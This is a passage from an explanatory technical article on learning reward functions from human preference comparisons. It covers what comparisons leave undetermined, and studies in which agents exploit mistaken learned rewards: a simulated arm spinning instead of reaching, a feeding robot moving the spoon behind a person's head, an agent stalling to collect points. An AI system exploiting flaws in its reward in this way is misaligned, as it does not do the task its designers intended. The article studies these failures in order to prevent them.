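| 0.5 also added to the 7 steps after finishing | 5.7 | 4.0 |

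As in the corridor example, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal the extra points. But the agent now earns more by stalling than by finishing, because it collects those points ten times instead of three. Any constant above 0.24 has this effect. Knox and colleagues prove that the partial return model leaves this constant undetermined whenever runs can differ in length, as they do in many tasks that end on success or failure.

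Normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero sets the constant only by convention. If the clips contain a lot of heavily penalised behaviour, the shift could easily exceed 0.24. Removing early endings, as Christiano and colleagues did, is safer because the agent then keeps collecting the constant after it finishes (last row of the table). People could also compare runs of different lengths. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 85% of people will prefer finishing in 3 steps to stalling for 10 under the original reward, but 14% with the extra 0.5, so their answers would show that the constant is wrong.

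Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons. One ambiguity concerns how credit is spread over the steps of a run. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

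Suppose a robot starts three steps from a goal and earns 1 point for reaching it and nothing otherwise, with no discount. If the three states before the goal have potentials of 0, ⅓ and ⅔ and the goal has 0, the new reward is ⅓ for each step towards the goal. The potentials cancel over a complete run from the start, so its total is the same as before and comparisons between such runs can't reveal the change. The change is harmless because the same policies remain best, and it may help the agent by giving it feedback before it reaches the goal.

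Short clips can reveal such a change. The robot's first two steps are worth 0 points under one reward and ⅔ of a point under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, including any added constant, if people judge clips of all lengths and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. But the comparisons allowed in the proof include some that nobody would ask a labeller to make, such as one step against an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, the comparisons don't determine the constant.

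The proof also requires that people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an agent can leave a room by a one-step shortcut that loses 3 points or a two-step detour that loses 1 point per step. The detour is better, but the shortcut would be better if it lost only 1.5 points. Someone who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because the shortcut is always the worst step. Knox and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove that error-free answers may not determine the best policy, and they make the detour longer to extend the argument to longer clips. If the person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, the frequency of their mistakes shows how bad the shortcut is, because they pick an ordinary step over the shortcut 88% of the time when the shortcut loses 3 points and 62% of the time when it loses 1.5.

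Single-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor. A reward of 2 points that arrives two steps from now is worth 1.62 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.5 with a factor of 0.5. An agent that could take 1 point immediately instead should wait in the first case but not in the second, yet a comparison of the two steps shows only that 2 points are better than 1.

| What stays open | When | Harmless for choosing the best policy? |
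|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every step | All clips have the same length | Only if the agent can't change how long a run lasts |
| Credit moved between steps by a potential | People compare only complete runs | Yes |
| Overall scale of the rewards | Answers contain no errors | Yes, unless the designer adds other rewards |
| Relative sizes of the rewards | Answers contain no errors | No |
| Rewards of transitions that can't occur | Always | Yes, until the environment changes |

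Skalse and colleagues also consider using the learned reward in a new environment, assuming that the reward for an action may depend on the state it leads to. If labels depend only on how valuable each action is in the old environment, the reward can be completely undetermined wherever actions have different effects in the new one. Regret-based labels are of this kind, so Knox and colleagues' guarantee that such labels determine the best policies holds only for the environment in which people judged the clips. For example, if a robot has only walked on dry floors, regret-based labels can't determine the reward for slipping on a wet one.

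### A reward model that passes its test

These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people answer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens with a limited dataset, using three simulated tasks. One is Reacher, with its jointed arm. In the other two, a robot either feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

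The trajectories ranged from good to useless because they came from trained agents that sometimes acted at random. For each task, a program labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from these labels. The researchers tested the network on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other trajectories, then trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

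| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs in the right order | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of agent trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of agent trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for the first agent | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second agent | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In the last two rows, the learned reward scores the worse agent above the better one on every task. The failure therefore came from the learned reward rather than the training algorithm, which had maximised the reward it was given.

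In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. High-reward states in the training data tended to have slightly faster joint movement, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the order of the recorded trajectories. But the agent could spin far faster than anything in the recordings, fast enough for the speed term to outweigh everything else.

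The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward falls as $|x|$ increases, but the learned reward fell as $x$ increased. Almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, where $x$ and $|x|$ are the same. At $x = -20$ cm, behind the head, $-|x|$ is −20 while $-x$ is +20, so the learned reward was higher there than at the mouth.

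In both cases the network learned the mistake when it fitted the labels, but the mistake did little harm until an agent began to maximise the reward. A test on similar trajectories couldn't expose it. The data may also have been less varied than the large number of labels suggests. Since 324 trajectories form exactly 52,326 pairs, the labels for each task probably covered only 324 different runs.

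Tien and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. Removing inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the Reacher agent. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose mistake involved an input that does affect the true reward. They also trained reward models on labels from two kinds of imperfect teacher, one that made random errors and one that skipped pairs of poor trajectories. These models did at least as well on the test pairs as a model trained on perfect labels, but the agents trained on them did far worse. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse agent than one with 98.5% accuracy that was trained on less data.

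Hiding information from the reward model harmed behaviour the most. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the feeding robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the same information missing, so the information was evidently needed to explain the labels rather than to perform the task.

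Itch scratching also failed, even with more labels, a larger network and all the relevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a ready-made input that indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratch. But a designer who can write a program to detect success has less need for comparisons.

### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a reward model can have a low average error while the policy that maximises it has high regret. This can happen even with only three actions.

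Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and C makes up only 1% of the data. A reward model is exactly right about A and B but gives C a reward of 1.1. Its average error is only 0.011 (1% of 1.1), but an agent that maximises the learned reward always chooses C and earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get from A, the largest possible loss. Counting misordered pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs include C and the model therefore orders at least 98% of them correctly.

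The error is an average over the data, while the agent's loss depends on the action it chooses. If every action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{reward lost} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

The model can rank a worse action above the best one only if its errors on the two actions add up to at least the true difference between them. Each error has a weight of at least $p$ in the average, so their sum can't exceed $\varepsilon/p$. In the example, the limit is 0.011/0.01, or 1.1 points. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require an average error below 0.001.

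For a fixed dataset in which every action appears, a small enough error guarantees good choices. But no error threshold works for every dataset, because the overrated action can always be rarer. A robot with several joints can move in so many ways that most movements never appear in the data. The spinning arm in Reacher was one of these missing movements, so $p$ was effectively zero and the bound gave no guarantee.

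### Training a second agent

Tien and colleagues trained their reward model on existing trajectories. When an agent and its reward model learn together, people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour, which should catch some of these mistakes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting reward can still fail when a new agent learns from it.

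They trained an agent and a reward model together, collecting comparisons throughout, then froze the reward model and used it to train another agent from scratch. A program supplied the labels, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips collected over 50 rounds.

The first agent trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. Longer training made the first agent better and the second agent worse. The pattern held over ten runs per setting, with five new agents trained on the reward from each run.

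McKinney and colleagues suspect that too few of the clips showed poor running. With 8 million steps, the first agent trained for about 160,000 steps between rounds of questions, compared with 20,000 in the shortest runs. It learned to run well after only a few rounds, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. A reward model trained on such clips may distinguish good running from very good running but give poor guidance to a new agent that is still falling over. The first agent no longer needed that guidance, so its performance didn't reveal the problem.

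This explanation fits the clips the researchers examined, but they didn't test it by adding more bad clips to the long runs. They also left out PEBBLE's initial exploration phase, which might have supplied a wider range of behaviour. On a small ten-by-ten grid, longer training didn't make the second agent worse.

A different failure appeared on a larger grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward by staying in one room. The first agent rarely entered the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave a very high reward to a place there. When a single network provided the reward, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

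Averaging five networks fixed this. Every new agent did at least as well as the first agent, whose performance hardly changed. The networks tend to make different mistakes about places they have no data for. If one network wrongly gives a location a reward of 20 and the other four give it 0, the average is 4. This may be too low for the agent to leave a room where each step really earns up to 10.

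A designer who only wants a working agent could keep the first agent and throw the reward away. But McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train another agent is really a way of learning policies. With offline methods, the designer can't keep the first agent, because these methods always train a new policy on a finished reward model.

Both studies used only simulators and programmed labels, so the researchers could measure the failures by scoring every agent with the true reward. With human labels, a designer could at least show people clips of the new agent alongside clips of known good behaviour, and check whether the reward model agrees with their choices. Accuracy on those pairs would be more informative than accuracy on pairs drawn from the original data.

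### New labels as the agent changes

New comparisons address failures like the one in Reacher. Once the arm starts to spin, a person can compare it with an arm that touches the target and choose the second. New comparisons were also the remedy for the endless rallies in Pong. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting labels repeatedly, though they explored this only in a preliminary way.

How strongly a new comparison corrects a wrong reward model depends on the loss. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning agent a return about 42 points higher than the reaching agent's. If a person compares two such runs and prefers the reaching one, cross-entropy corrects the model at full strength. Soft-TAC and the version of cross-entropy that assumes 10% of answers are random barely correct it, and RIME would reverse the person's correct answer. Shorter clips should reduce the problem because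 the gap in predicted returns would be smaller.

Fresh labels don't determine the constant in the stalling example if all clips have the same length. They also don't ensure that a new agent can learn from the reward, as the HalfCheetah runs show. To make that possible, the dataset has to keep covering the behaviour of agents early in training, even after the first agent no longer behaves that way.

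### Staying close to the recordings

When no new labels are available, the agent can avoid behaviour that the reward model hasn't seen. Tien and colleagues tried adding a direct penalty for differences between the agent's behaviour and the training data, but the agent did even worse. They attribute this to the extra network that estimated the penalty, which gave the agent something else to exploit.

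Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with imitation. Their method, DTR, is for offline learning, where an overestimated reward can lead an agent to combine parts of different recordings into a route that nobody recorded. Their example is a small map where the learned reward for one step is 3 instead of 2. The other numbers in this version are invented to complete the example.

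| Route | Recorded? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | yes | 4 | 5 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | no | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The overestimated step leads from state 4 to state 5. The learned reward still puts the four recorded routes in the right order, so error-free comparisons between them wouldn't reveal the mistake. But an agent that starts at state 1 and maximises the learned reward will choose the unrecorded route and get a true return of 2.5 instead of 3. An agent that imitates the best recorded route from state 1 will go through state 3.

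Imitation alone would also stop the agent from combining good parts of different recordings, which is often how offline learning improves on its data. DTR therefore minimises

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda\, Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value under the learned reward. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, given their returns, and only later shifts towards actions with high estimated values.

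Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, with labels from crowdworkers. DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 73.3 for a standard reward model followed by implicit Q-learning and 67.5 for a Decision Transformer, which only imitates. Flow to Better, the best earlier method, averaged 77.4, but that figure comes from its own paper, not a new run under the same conditions. A method more similar to DTR, which also combines imitation with estimated values, averaged 78.3. Keeping $\lambda$'s main factor constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6.

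Across six datasets with a simulated hand, DTR had the best average score (49, compared with 41 for plain imitation). But plain imitation did better on both datasets with a pen, where staying close to the recordings was apparently the better strategy.

These results support DTR as a way to train policies on imperfect rewards, but they don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding overestimated rewards. The paper also proves a limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one, but only for a different procedure, which plans for the least favourable reward consistent with the labels. DTR doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, so they could still lead to bad behaviour if someone later used the reward to train an agent without the imitation term.

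### Asking for reasons

Another approach is to ask people why they preferred a clip. Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is red in every training clip. The comparisons alone can't show whether the person cares about size or colour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, addresses spurious features such as colour when the reward model is fitted to the labels, before any agent trains on it.

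A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable network turns the trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points along $\psi$ and a part at right angles to it, which splits the reward into two parts that add up:

$$r(\tau) = r_{\parallel}(\tau) + r_{\perp}(\tau).$$

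The cross-entropy loss applies only to $r_{\parallel}$, the part aligned with the reason. In the stricter of two versions, a second loss penalises any difference in the other part between the two trajectories:

$$\big(r_{\perp}(\tau_A)-r_{\perp}(\tau_B)\big)^2.$$

A further term keeps the aligned part from taking over the whole reward. Suppose the preferred trajectory leads by 2 points in the aligned part and by 3 in the rest. An ordinary reward model's loss on the total lead of 5 is 0.007, so further training on this comparison changes almost nothing. ReCouPLe has a cross-entropy loss of 0.13 on the lead of 2 and a penalty of 9 on the other 3 points, before weighting, so training reduces the unexplained difference.

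The network can't learn from the words alone what a larger cube looks like. If the larger cube were always red, the network could place colour along the "larger" direction and satisfy both losses. ReCouPLe therefore also relies on training several tasks together. The larger cube was red for picking and pulling but blue for placing and pushing, while the reason stayed the same. Colour could then explain all the labels only if the network learned a different rule for each kind of movement.

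Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models after swapping the colours. The table shows how many pairs the models ordered correctly, using the stricter version of ReCouPLe.

| Test | One task, no reasons | Several tasks, no reasons | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, trained on two tasks | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Placing, trained on two tasks | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Average of four tasks | 80.6% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
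| Average of four tasks, camera images | 32.3% | 70.5% | 98.5% |

The paper's claim of up to 1.5 times the accuracy matches the first row (82% against 54%), but there ReCouPLe was trained on two tasks and the weaker model on one. ReCouPLe was about 1.4 times as accurate as the model that was also trained on both tasks. When the models were given the robot's state and trained on all four tasks, reasons hardly helped on average. The benefit is much clearer with camera images. The models trained on one task without reasons did worse than chance with these images, which suggests that they had mostly learned to detect a colour.

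Reasons may not be necessary for every pair, since ReCouPLe got 78% right on the picking task with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. Varying the wording of the reasons raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%. After training on three related tasks, it reached 66% on a new task without a wall, compared with 55% for a model without reasons.

A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and each reason was always relevant to the choice. People may give a plausible reason that had little to do with their choice, and ReCouPLe would push the reward towards the wrong feature. ReCouPLe would probably not have helped the feeding robot, because $x$ and $|x|$ fit the correct reason, "the spoon is closer to the mouth", equally well as long as the spoon always approaches from the front.

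In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared 350 pairs of routes for a simulated off-road robot and explained their choices with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward network had a second output that learned to predict these tags. Unlike in ReCouPLe, the reward itself did not have to depend on the stated reason. The tags could influence the reward only through the layers that both outputs shared.

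The researchers also tried penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which addresses the ambiguity about how credit is spread. They added the learned reward, with a weight of 0.2, to an ordinary task reward. Three annotators then judged the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

| Training of the reward model | Success rate | Preferred by annotators |
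|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With reasons and penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons made the routes much more popular with the annotators, but the penalty improved both measures more and required no extra answers. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty again did slightly better than reasons alone, though combining the two gave the highest success rate. The combination also kept the robot furthest from obstacles at both weights. Nayak and colleagues did not test whether reasons protect the reward model from spurious features, so the evidence for that use still comes from ReCouPLe's programmed labels.
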